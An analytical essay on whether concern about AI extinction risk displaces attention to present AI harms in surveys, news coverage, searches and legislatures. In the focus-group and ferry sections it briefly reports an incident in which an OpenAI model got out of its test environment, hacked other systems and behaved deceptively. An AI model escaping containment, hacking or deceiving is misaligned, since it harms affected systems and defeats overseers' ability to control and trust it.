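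They argue that forced choices are closer to real life, where people must set priorities. This is true for a campaigner with one leaflet. But a person who chooses the message about jobs has not necessarily become less worried about extinction, and would not necessarily worry more about jobs if nobody talked about extinction. The survey had no group that saw only one theme and did not measure concern before and after, so it is evidence about which message works best, but it does not test whether worry about one risk reduces worry about another.

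The authors work for campaigning and advocacy organisations and say they aim to mobilise the public behind regulation of AI. They take existential risk seriously, so they had no obvious motive to make messages about it perform badly. But they wrote the messages, and three sentences are a small sample of the ways to describe a danger. One of the three mental health messages lowered that theme's average. Weapons of mass destruction, also a catastrophic risk, drew modest interest, most of all among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Extinction in particular performed poorly, and large-scale danger did better when it had a familiar form.

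### Starting with present harms

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend leading with everyday concerns and expecting these to raise the salience of AI in general. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (summer 2026) bears on whether an audience that has just heard about everyday concerns will still listen to a warning about catastrophe. It describes two rounds of focus groups in the United States, with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to record their moment-to-moment reactions.

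The script began with present problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, and only later turned to catastrophe. In the first round, in July, it cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, in August, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model had got out of its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with that story, and participants stopped treating the future risks as scaremongering. Most had not heard of the incident.

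This is the closest thing to a test of the reverse direction, and it gives no sign that hearing about present harms makes people less open to concerns about larger ones. But the evidence is weak. Every group heard about the present harms first, so it is unclear how people would have responded to the warning alone. The second script also differed in other ways, such as acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. And people who have spent an hour in a focus group hearing reasons to fear AI may be more willing to accept another than they would be at home.

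In the first round, participants supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of dangerous incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies, all of which people who fear extinction also want. Concern about jobs and children may have been enough to win support for them. If so, worry about some AI risks can lead people to support policies against other risks they don't worry about, which makes the question of whether worry spreads seem less decisive.

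## Do news coverage and public interest shift from one AI risk to another?

During the pandemic, Britons stayed worried about climate change but tweeted about it much less. Attention to AI risks could shift in the same way. A person who still thinks biased hiring software is a serious problem may read less about it, either because editors are running warnings of extinction instead or because she finds those warnings more interesting. Experiments that measure worry, such as Hoes and Gilardi's, can't detect this shift in attention, so the evidence has to come from counts of news stories and searches.

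### Disaster news and the Olympics

In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day, a month after the Columbine massacre, a 15-year-old shot and wounded six classmates at a school in suburban Atlanta. The American networks covered the shooting extensively but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no relief from the US government. About a year earlier, a similar storm had struck India when there was less competing news. The networks covered that one, the American ambassador declared it a disaster two days later, and its victims received relief.

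Two storms prove little, because they may have differed in ways that mattered to the ambassador. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U. S. Disaster Relief*, looked for the same pattern in about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. Severe disasters attract both reporters and aid, so comparing disasters that made the news with those that did not would not isolate the effect of coverage. The researchers needed what economists call an instrument, in this case something that affects coverage but is unrelated to how much help the victims need.

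One of their instruments was the Olympic Games, during which the networks broadcast an average of 3.6 stories a day about them. The other was news pressure, the number of minutes a typical evening newscast gave to its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. Pressure was very high on the day in October 1995 when a jury acquitted the former football star O. J. Simpson of murder. The top three stories took up an average of 16.5 minutes, and NBC covered only the verdict.

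The networks covered about 10% of the disasters, and the United States sent relief to about 20%. When the top three stories took up an extra 2.4 minutes, a disaster's chance of making the news fell by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief fell by 3. During the Olympics, the chance of coverage fell by about 5 points and the chance of relief by about 6. These are large effects, given how few disasters made the news.

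If other news affects relief only by pushing disasters off the air, then the effect of coverage on relief is the fall in relief divided by the fall in coverage. For news pressure that is 3/4, so coverage raises the chance of relief by about 75 percentage points for disasters that make the news only when little else is happening. Eisensee and Strömberg used both instruments together and got 68 points, with a standard error of 25. The Olympics alone give a figure above 100 points, which is more than a probability can change. That estimate may be imprecise, or the Games may distract officials as well as reporters. Neither possibility casts doubt on the fall in coverage.

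The disasters that lost coverage were borderline cases. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake would have made the news whatever else was happening. Of the disasters that made the news, 85% did so on only one day, so losing a story often meant losing all coverage. By the same reasoning, a warning about extinction is unlikely to keep a lawsuit over a teenager's death off the front page, but it might keep an audit of hiring software out of the news entirely.

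One of the study's results supports spillover. When Eisensee and Strömberg tested whether the networks grew tired of disasters, they found that a disaster was about 7% more likely to get coverage if the networks had covered one of the same type, on another continent, in the previous three days. Coverage of an earthquake in Peru may therefore make an earthquake in Turkey more newsworthy. They warned that the result could also reflect a time when Americans happened to be interested in disasters.

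The result for similar disasters may be the better guide to AI risks, because extinction and bias are both about AI, whereas the Olympics and a flood are unrelated. But that result applies only to disasters of the same type. It suggests that one lawsuit over a chatbot will help the next such lawsuit get into the news. It gives much less reason to think the lawsuit will help a story about extinction. Also, unlike a newscast, which has a fixed length, a news website can always publish another article, although its reporters and readers still have limited time.

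### Two targets of blame for one ferry disaster

Meredith Whittaker suspected that talk of AI extinction was diverting attention. The South Korean government faced a similar suspicion after the Sewol ferry capsized on 16 April 2014, killing more than 300 people, most of them high-school students. Many South Koreans blamed President Park Geun-hye's government for a badly organised rescue. Police then began a nationwide hunt for the ferry's owner, Yu Byung-eun, and critics suspected the government of using him as a scapegoat to divert attention from itself.

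In *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, Jang and Park (2017) tested whether attention to Yu displaced attention to the government. For each of the 122 days after the sinking, they counted the articles, tweets and blog posts that mentioned both the ferry and the government, and those that mentioned both the ferry and Yu. They then estimated how the first count varied with the second, allowing for longer trends and the day of the week. The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much a series usually varies.

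| Where | Difference in attention to the government when attention to Yu was one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|
| Online news as a whole | −0.29 |
| Two conservative newspapers | −0.28 and −0.37 |
| Two liberal newspapers | −0.42 and −0.38 |
| Twitter | −0.36 |
| Blogs | −0.25 |

The pattern was at least as strong in the liberal newspapers as in the conservative ones, even though the liberal papers had a political reason to keep the story on the government. This suggests that displacement can happen without anyone planning it. If the same is true of AI, editors who care a great deal about AI bias might still cover it less during a scare about extinction.

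The result for Twitter is more surprising, because nothing limits the number of tweets. Jang and Park suggest that people's attention was the constraint. Another possibility is that Twitter users were following the news. Earlier news stories about Yu helped predict tweets about him, but earlier tweets did not help predict the news. For the government, neither news stories nor tweets helped predict the other, so following the news could explain why tweets about Yu rose but not why tweets about the government fell.

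The strength of this evidence for displacement depends on whether the figures are daily volumes, as the article describes them, or proportions of coverage, as its graph shows. If they are proportions, extra stories about Yu would have lowered the government's share even if the number of stories about the government had not fallen. If they are volumes, the evidence is considerably stronger, because a big day for ferry news would normally raise both counts.

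Even then, attention to Yu jumped when he was found dead, and the government may have been out of the news that week for unrelated reasons. Jang and Park's method cannot rule this out, but Eisensee and Strömberg's can, because the timing of the Olympics does not depend on when floods happen.

In AI news, the closest parallel would be a dispute over what a single incident means. When an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and hacked others, a reporter could have written about a careless company or about machines escaping human control, and a short article might have had room for only one. An extinction warning and a study of biased software may compete for a reporter's time, but they are not rival explanations of the same event, so the ferry study gives little reason to expect them to compete as strongly.

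### Searches after the 2023 alarm

In 2023, Erich Grunewald used Google searches to run an early test on AI concerns themselves. He works in AI governance and has said he is closer to people who worry about extinction than to those who focus on present harms. He noticed that many people had asserted or denied the distraction claim without looking at any data.

He first compared the months after ChatGPT's launch with the period after extinction became a prominent subject in the spring of 2023. Searches for algorithmic bias rose by 0.5 standard deviations, those for AI ethics by 1.0 and those for copyright by 1.3, while searches for autonomous weapons fell by 0.5. Most of the critics of extinction talk also attracted more searches, and several gained Twitter followers faster. Whittaker, Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump in followers around that time or soon after. Some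 of those new followers may have been interested in arguments against extinction talk rather than in bias.

These rises are hard to interpret because growing interest in AI can increase both kinds of concern even if they compete for attention. After the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, searches for bias would probably have risen even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Grunewald tried to remove this common cause with a statistical model of searches since January 2022. The model assumes that interest in AI affects both interest in extinction and interest in, say, algorithmic bias, and that interest in extinction may also affect interest in bias. In symbols,

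bias = β × extinction + γ × AI + u

extinction = δ × AI + v

Here β is the effect he wanted to estimate, while u and v stand for everything else that influences the two kinds of search. Suppose all three series are measured in standard deviations, with γ = 0.6, δ = 0.8 and β = −0.2, so that interest in extinction draws some interest away from bias. Someone who compared only the two kinds of search would get β + γδ = −0.2 + 0.48 = +0.28 and mistake displacement for spillover. Adding interest in AI to the calculation gives the correct −0.2, as long as u and v are unrelated.

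Grunewald applied the model to 14 topics, people and organisations. For ten, the estimated effect of interest in extinction was indistinguishable from zero. The table gives the estimated effects, in standard deviations, for the four exceptions and for algorithmic bias.

| Searches for | Estimated effect of interest in extinction | 95% interval | Change after the 2023 alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
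| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

If the model is right, extinction talk reduced interest in copyright, even though searches for copyright rose more than searches for any other topic. The model also implies that extinction talk raised interest in Bender, although searches for her fell slightly. These results are compatible because the first column compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, while the last column compares two periods.

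Grunewald himself calls the evidence weak, and he thinks the model probably omits other common causes. For instance, a new chatbot might lead people to search for both extinction and bias without searching for AI as such. Even a small omission can change the estimate a lot. In the example above, interest in AI accounts for 64% of the variation in extinction searches, which leaves only 36% from which to estimate β. If u and v have a covariance of 0.072, the estimate is too high by 0.072/0.36 = 0.2, so a true effect of −0.2 would appear as zero. An omission in the opposite direction could hide spillover in the same way, so the ten results near zero are not strong evidence of no effect.

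As a check, he tested whether the model could detect effects that almost certainly exist, such as interest in extinction leading people to look up those who warn about it. The estimates were +0.3 for the computer scientist Stuart Russell, +0.2 for Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, only +0.1 for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued in *Time* for shutting down AI development, and −0.1 for the safety researcher Paul Christiano. It is hard to believe that interest in extinction raised interest in Bender four times as much as in Yudkowsky, though reporters covering such warnings often ask critics for a response. Since the model's estimates of such obvious effects are small and uneven, it could easily miss a moderate effect on bias.

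The model holds interest in AI constant, so it also leaves out any spillover that occurs because extinction talk makes people curious about AI in general. This makes the positive results a little more impressive, but two positive and two negative results among 14 don't favour either side.

Grunewald also pointed out that searches about extinction peaked in the spring of 2023 and soon fell. Such a brief rise in interest is a weak test of whether lasting interest would displace other concerns.

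### News about AI harms

The autumn of 2026 could have provided a better test. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes the risk that AI might escape human control as an increasingly pressing concern, with the leaders of AI companies themselves calling for a slowdown. A count of news by type of AI risk could show whether coverage of present harms fell, held steady or rose between August and October, but neither such a count nor a search study like Grunewald's seems to be public for those months.

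The nearest thing to a continuous count of reported AI incidents is the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it uses a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. In the monitor, the OECD states that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. At a conference in January 2026, however, the OECD described the number of reported incidents as rising and their share of AI-related events as stable.

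On either description, reports of harm have increased despite growth in other AI news, though they might have increased faster without it. Little of that other news may be about extinction. *Perceptions of AI* (2026), a study of 6,006 articles from January to June by the media-monitoring company CARMA, found that AI's image was shifting from a productivity tool to strategic infrastructure. Stories about chips or data centres may be much more likely than stories about extinction to take a reporter's time away from investigating a biased hiring program.

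The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* comes closer to comparing one risk with another. It sorts reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and fake images or audio, and finds that some themes are gaining share, some come and go, and others are declining. These trends can't establish that one risk displaced another, because a gain in one theme's share always lowers the share left for the rest. The OECD's monitor also suits present harms better than extinction, because it tracks events that caused harm or plausibly could have, and an open letter about superintelligence may not qualify.

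Other studies indicate how much coverage extinction gets, though not how that changes over time. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that socioeconomic and environmental risks got the most coverage in the six countries it examined. *Disappointment or hype?* found that three leading American newspapers emphasised AI's everyday uses and current effects over speculation about the future. Across a wider sample of outlets in 27 countries, existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of environmental risks. Environmental risks can rank near the top or at the bottom depending on whether researchers group them with economic ones, so small differences in rank mean little.

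If extinction gets little coverage in normal times, it can't be displacing much coverage of other risks. Suppose it accounts for 5 of every 100 stories about AI risks. If that doubled while the total stayed the same, the other risks would lose 5 of their 95 stories. But if an alarm raised extinction to 40 stories and the total still didn't grow, they would lose 35. The snapshots make large, constant displacement unlikely, but they give no evidence about a period like autumn 2026.

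### Polls during the alarm

Polls were more common than counts of news stories. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans were nonetheless "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. In the October poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and most did about limiting environmental harm.

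So concern about misuse and jobs was still widespread at the height of the alarm. This is evidence against the strongest version of displacement, in which a scare about extinction leaves people indifferent to AI's other risks, but it doesn't show whether concern about jobs would have been higher without the scare. These questions also measure worry and priorities, not attention.

Gallup's open question about the country's most important problem is closer to a measure of attention. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* lists the technology category at 1% in the two polls after July, apparently those for August and September. Categories that might include concerns about AI's present harms also grew little earlier in the year. From January to July, answers about unemployment moved between 1% and 3% with no clear trend, and "children's needs" never exceeded 1%, according to Gallup.

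Few respondents therefore still named AI even as the alarm began, and the poll is too small to detect shifts in concern from one AI risk to another. In a sample of 1,200 people, 1% is 12 people, and Gallup does not separate those thinking of extinction from those thinking of deepfakes or their children's chatbots.

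## Does one way of describing AI drive out others among policymakers?

A committee can hear many concerns about AI but, as in the example of cloned-voice fraud, it tends to write a law around one definition of the problem. Legislators may worry about both bias and secrecy in hiring software, yet pass a law that addresses only the secrecy. Ways of describing a problem may therefore compete even when the underlying concerns don't.

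Frames about risk also compete with frames that are not about risk. A legislator who sees hiring software mainly as a source of economic growth, or as an industry that China must not be allowed to lead, may want no new law. People who worry about bias and people who worry about extinction could both lose more to these frames than to each other.

### Three frames on Twitter

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) is the fullest early test, covering 2017 to 2019. Schiff searched about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles for three frames. The innovation frame presents AI as a source of economic growth, the competition frame presents it as a contest with China, and the ethics frame covers bias, inequality, transparency, human rights and safety. A message counted towards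 a frame if it contained at least one of that frame's keywords, so a single message could count towards all three, and the shares need not add up to 100%.

| Messages from Congress | Number | Share of AI messages, 2017 to 2019 | Change when public attention was one standard deviation higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 1,477 | | +22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation frame | 417 | Steady, mostly 20–50% | +20.2% | 0.015 |
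| Ethics frame | 413 | From near 0% to about 50% | +13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition frame | 187 | From near 0% to about 25% | +3.7% | 0.733 |

Innovation held steady as the other two frames grew, even though ethics overtook it. If frames drove one another out, it should have declined. One reason it didn't may be that many messages used none of the three frames. The three counts add up to 1,017, so this was true of at least 460 of the 1,477 messages. In early 2017, when ethics and competition barely appeared, at least half of the messages in a typical week must have used none of the frames. Ethics and competition could grow by appearing in messages like these, without replacing innovation.

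This is good evidence that politicians can talk about AI in more ways without dropping the old ones, but tweets are a weak test because a politician can always post another. Members of Congress also posted fewer than seven messages about AI in an average week, so a few enthusiasts could change each frame's share considerably. Because the ethics frame includes both bias and safety, the figures can't show whether those two compete. Schiff notes that a separate "AI safety" frame has since become more popular.

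The last two columns of the table show whether Congress follows the public. Schiff's main model tests whether Congress posted more in weeks when the public did, after accounting for how each series carries over from one week to the next. In a week when public tweeting about AI was one standard deviation higher, Congress posted about 1.5 more messages than its average of 6.7, a rise of 22%. The rise was similar for innovation, but there was no statistically significant rise for ethics. Schiff concluded that the public influences Congress only when the public talks about AI in general or about its economic side.

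That conclusion is too strong for the ethics frame. The p-value of 0.149 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −5% to +31%, which includes the 20% found for innovation. Congress may have been just as responsive on ethics, with too few messages to show it.

Schiff warns that the model can't safely establish causes, since a scandal could set both the public and Congress talking in the same week. But he thinks a common cause is less likely because the relationship is so lopsided. Higher congressional attention went with only 2.4% more public tweets. This argument is weaker than it looks. In a simple regression of one series on another,

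percentage change in Y = r × (standard deviation of Y / mean of Y)

where r is the correlation between the two series, which is the same in both directions. Seven messages a week will swing much more, in proportion, than 31,000 public tweets. The percentage for Congress would therefore be larger even if neither group influenced the other. Schiff's models are more complicated than this, but the p-values for the two directions are nearly identical (0.003 and 0.002), as the formula would lead one to expect.

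His second model is better evidence about who influences whom, because it uses messages from earlier weeks to predict later ones. In that model, public attention accounted for 9–10% of the variation in congressional attention to AI, while Congress had no detectable influence on the public. But this may only show that the public reacts to events faster than politicians do. Neither model tests whether messages using one frame reduced the number using another, so the study's only evidence on displacement is the trend in each frame's share of messages.

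### Senate hearings and state reports

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses, and then senators, repeatedly said that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must build it to protect American values and the country's lead.

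Leach argues that the promise of future benefits made present harms seem worth accepting. The belief that AI is inevitable had a more specific effect on Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee. It led him to rule out one remedy, a pause in development, though he still worried about advanced AI. He thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

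Leach is openly critical of the industry and quotes representative passages without counting how often senators raised particular harms, so the analysis can't establish that talk of benefits reduced talk of harm. Two of the six hearings were about election deepfakes and the future of journalism, both present concerns. It is also unclear how far industry dominated the hearings, because Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants but elsewhere says that 21 people testified.

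Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, examined reports from 18 state AI committees, nearly all published since 2023. They compared the risks in these reports with those in 65 research documents already sorted in a widely used catalogue of AI risks.

| Risk | State reports that mention it | Research documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 61% | 63% |
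| Lack of transparency | 50% | 33% |
| Misinformation | 44% | 46% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 0% | 48% |

The research documents would be expected to cover more risks, because the catalogue chose them for classifying risks. But the pattern is hard to reconcile with the fear that talk of extinction pushes bias off the agenda. Most of these committees were working after the warnings of 2023, and discrimination was still among the risks they mentioned most, while none of their reports discussed AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. Someone worried about catastrophe might suspect that attention to bias displaced attention to extinction, but a simpler explanation is that state officials think about schools, hospitals and hiring, and either regard rogue AI as a problem for Washington or don't take it seriously.

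The committees gave more attention to benefits than to risks. Migineishvili and colleagues scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it discussed the benefits of AI in a sector, and did the same for risks. For government services, the 18 reports scored 30 out of a possible 36 on benefits and 21 on risks. They mentioned no risks for agriculture. But the two subjects often appeared together. Fifteen of the reports gave responsible governance as a reason for studying AI and eleven gave economic growth, so at least eight gave both.

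New Jersey's committee consulted 35 outsiders, including 19 from industry and three from civic groups. Nature's 2023 editorial had warned about this kind of imbalance.

### The race with China

In Congress, the strongest rival to describing AI in terms of risk has been describing it as a race with China. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, called this race "now the dominant congressional concern" about AI. Its author had testified to House committees in favour of light regulation and wants Congress to override many state AI laws, so welcomed the change.

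The main evidence is a contrast between two Senate hearings. In May 2023 senators discussed licences and new regulators at a hearing called "Oversight of A.I." A hearing two years later was called "Winning the AI Race", and the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted to remove restraints on the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for regulation at the first hearing, but at the second he said that requiring approval before a release would be "disastrous".

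The contrast is real, but it doesn't show that one frame drove out another in senators' minds, because different committees held the hearings and control of the Senate had passed from Democrats to Republicans in between. Cruz's concern about China was also not new. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) quotes him warning in 2016 about ceding leadership in AI to China. Leach found the same theme at the 2023 hearing, where the Democratic senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce Communist Party values. The frame was already in use, and by 2025 the people who cared most about it were choosing the titles of hearings. It still didn't take up the whole agenda. A companion piece from the R Street Institute shows that, of the three House hearings at which the author testified that spring, one was about China, one about state and European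 rules, and one about the government's own use of AI.

Public statements may understate how much China matters to policymakers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who had private conversations with senior officials under President Biden. The officials mentioned ethics, misinformation and job losses, but always came back to keeping China from winning. This account is second-hand and the officials are unnamed. But if it is accurate, a count of public messages like Schiff's could show several frames in wide use even while one of them was guiding decisions.

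Even when one frame dominates, policymakers can use it to argue for different policies. In early 2026, according to Roll Call, Republicans cited the race with China to justify lighter regulation, faster permits and more coal power for data centres. Gregory Meeks, a senior House Democrat, cited it to justify tighter controls on chip exports. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, said politicians used the race to "unlock" policies that ought to stand on their own merits. If he is right, politicians use the frame partly to promote policies they already wanted.

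Policymakers who describe AI as a race can also be concerned about safety. In May 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to agree on some kind of AI safety protocol. He said an agreement was possible only because the United States was ahead.

Some members of Congress rank one concern above the rest. *What Washington says about AGI*, a forum post, describes using one AI model to research every member's public statements and another to score them. The author judged that about 20 members took artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board, seriously. Several spoke only about losing to China. Nancy Mace, a Republican, said that if the country fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". But Nathaniel Moran, another Republican focused on China, also wanted investment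 in ways to understand and control advanced AI. The author calls the scores noisy, and the models found no substantial statement on AI from 151 members. These quotations show that a politician's concern about China can either compete or combine with concern about other AI risks, but they don't show how often each happens.

### Frames divide by party

Frames may also survive side by side because different parties adopt them. *Framing AI Regulation in Congress* (Listokin, 2026) examines the 2025 debate over a moratorium on state AI laws. Republicans emphasised competitiveness and national security, while Democrats emphasised privacy, equity and child safety, and objected to the procedure. The proposal got little sustained attention from either side, perhaps because it was part of a much larger budget bill.

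The split was visible across Congress by mid-2026. For NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, a journalist sorted 256 members by their statements and bills. Nearly 70% of Republicans seemed positive about AI and nearly 60% of Democrats seemed critical, with fewer than 15% of each party taking the opposite view. The journalist acknowledges that the sorting was subjective. About a dozen Democrats moved out of the "critical" group after their offices were asked to check it, which suggests some did not want to choose between warning about AI and welcoming it.

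Parliaments elsewhere show a similar division. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments, found that parties of the left and right differed only modestly in how much attention they gave the subject but sharply in what they said about it. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear diagnosis presented AI as a threat to work, while parties of the right overwhelmingly stressed opportunity. Social democrats presented it as a threat and as an opportunity at similar rates.

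If each party has its own frame, an election can change which frame shapes the law without changing anyone's mind. But the events of autumn 2026 suggest that differences between the parties can also narrow quickly. In September, LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that members of both parties were proposing policies because they feared that developers were losing control of their most advanced models. Cruz, who had presided over "Winning the AI Race" 16 months earlier, was negotiating a safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader John Thune. The same month, Solender (2026) described in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* how Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley were pressing for a vote on their own bill.

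Policymakers agreed that there was a problem but not on a law to address it. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes this partly to President Trump's opposition to regulation. Warnings about human survival had made the news, but according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a fairly weak one on AI's effect on household electricity bills.

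Proposals still covered a wide range of issues. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), published in December, describes pending bills on copyright, kill switches, cyberattacks, superintelligence and the protection of minors. Nobody seems to have repeated Schiff's count for these months, so it is unclear whether senators talked less about China or added another concern, and Cruz's negotiations are consistent with either.

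### What happens when legislators write the bill

The best evidence of one frame driving out another comes from state laws. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and traced four debates over AI laws that passed. They asked the legislators to choose between the view that AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and its risks manageable, and the view that its social and ethical risks are a major concern. The second view was chosen by 73% overall, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. The parties were therefore close, at least on the general question, though only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part and the survey predates ChatGPT.

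People disagreed more once a bill named a particular risk. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. Its supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that the software was not biased. One legislator denied that the bias existed. A representative of defence lawyers said that cash bail was the real injustice and the danger from algorithms was speculative.

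The bill's Republican sponsor then argued for transparency instead, saying that people needed to see inside the "black box". Legislators removed the requirement to prove the software free from bias but kept the requirement to open it to public inspection. The amended bill passed unanimously. Lack of transparency had replaced bias as the definition of the problem, although outsiders could still use the published information to look for bias.

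The sponsor's main ally was the American Bail Coalition, whose members insure bail and stood to lose business if courts replaced cash bail with software. People who cared about civil liberties and people who wanted to slow down a competitor therefore both supported transparency, without having to accept each other's reasons.

Illinois first passed a bipartisan law requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, the state amended the law over the opposition of some Republicans. Employers that relied entirely on AI to choose candidates for in-person interviews now had to report applicants' race and ethnicity. A frame displaced from one bill can evidently return in the next. The first law may have helped by establishing that the state could regulate hiring software, though two laws in one state aren't enough evidence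 to show that.

One tactic behind these debates is to present a proposal as part of whichever policy area gives it the best chance, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". Unlike looking for a friendly committee, this changes the kind of subject the proposal seems to be. In 2021 Colorado legislators debated AI in insurance mainly as racial discrimination and voted along party lines. The next year they debated a facial recognition bill that covered schools as well as the police, and discrimination was one of several problems they discussed. The facial recognition bill won Republican votes, including some from vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

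The change of definition may not be the only reason the second bill fared better. Ten insurance associations had asked legislators to reject or radically amend the first bill, and no academics testified on it. Six academics supported the second, and only two witnesses opposed it. The study also leaves out bills that failed, so it can't show how often a divisive definition stops a bill from passing.

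None of the four laws dealt with catastrophic risk, but the Idaho bill suggests how sponsors might narrow a federal safety bill. To win Republican votes, they could keep tests for cyberattacks and weapons but drop tests for racial bias, even if the committee had spent a whole day hearing about bias.

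## How much room do legislatures have for AI?

A bill that both parties could accept may still fail because the legislature never votes on it. Floor time is short, but an hour that Congress spends on chatbots and children might otherwise have gone to farm subsidies, not to rogue AI. Whether AI bills take time from one another depends on what is scarce at each step of the legislative process and on which other bills are waiting.

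### From introduction to signature

A member of Congress can introduce a bill with almost no effort. Members have introduced nearly 83,000 since 2015, or about 14,000 in each two-year Congress. One member can introduce bills on bias, deepfakes and extinction on the same day, so these concerns do not have to compete at this step.

Each bill then goes to one or more committees, and most get no further. A committee needs staff who understand the subject, days for hearings, and a markup, a meeting where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Different committees can do this at the same time. The Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that AI falls within the jurisdiction of more than two dozen congressional committees. At least eight held hearings on it in one six-month period, on subjects including deepfakes, schools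 and the power consumption of data centres. By October 2025 almost every committee was holding hearings and introducing bills on AI, according to BGR Group's *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025).

Legislatures have more trouble finding expertise than finding room for hearings. Congress has few specialists of its own. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* points out that the chipmaker Nvidia employs many chip experts but has a commercial interest in the rules on chip sales. An aide who spends a month learning about biological weapons can't spend that month learning about software used in hiring, though some of her expertise may carry over.

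A broad bill has to get through more committees than a narrow one. Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte put together a wide-ranging AI package in 2026, and PYMNTS (2026) noted that several committees would each have to consider and vote on their own sections. With little of the year's calendar left, the package looked like a placeholder for the next Congress. Putting several AI concerns into one bill may save drafting time, but it gives more committee chairs a chance to delay it.

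A bill that leaves committee needs floor time. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills get it. In the Senate, a bill can pass in minutes if nobody opposes it, but a single determined opponent can make it take a week or more. The majority leader must then ask the chamber to end debate, which takes 60 of the 100 votes, and senators can use up to 30 more hours even after that vote succeeds. The leader may have to do this twice, first to begin work on the bill and again to finish it.

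Both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Signing a bill takes almost no time, so only a lack of willingness can stop it at this last step. Unfinished bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, and their sponsors have to start again.

### Ways round the shortage

The Senate can pass a bill by unanimous consent, without a debate or a recorded vote, if no senator objects. It passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act this way in February 2025, and the president signed it that May. The act bans publishing intimate images without the subject's consent and explicitly covers AI deepfakes. A bill that passes this way uses so little floor time that it can hardly displace another.

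But one senator's objection is enough to block unanimous consent. If each of the 100 senators independently had a 1% chance of objecting, a bill would get through 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the time. At 3% each, it would get through about 5% of the time. Unanimous consent suits a ban on deepfake pornography much better than a rule that even a few senators think would slow the industry down.

Passing one chamber quickly may also achieve little. In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, but Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) showed no further progress by August.

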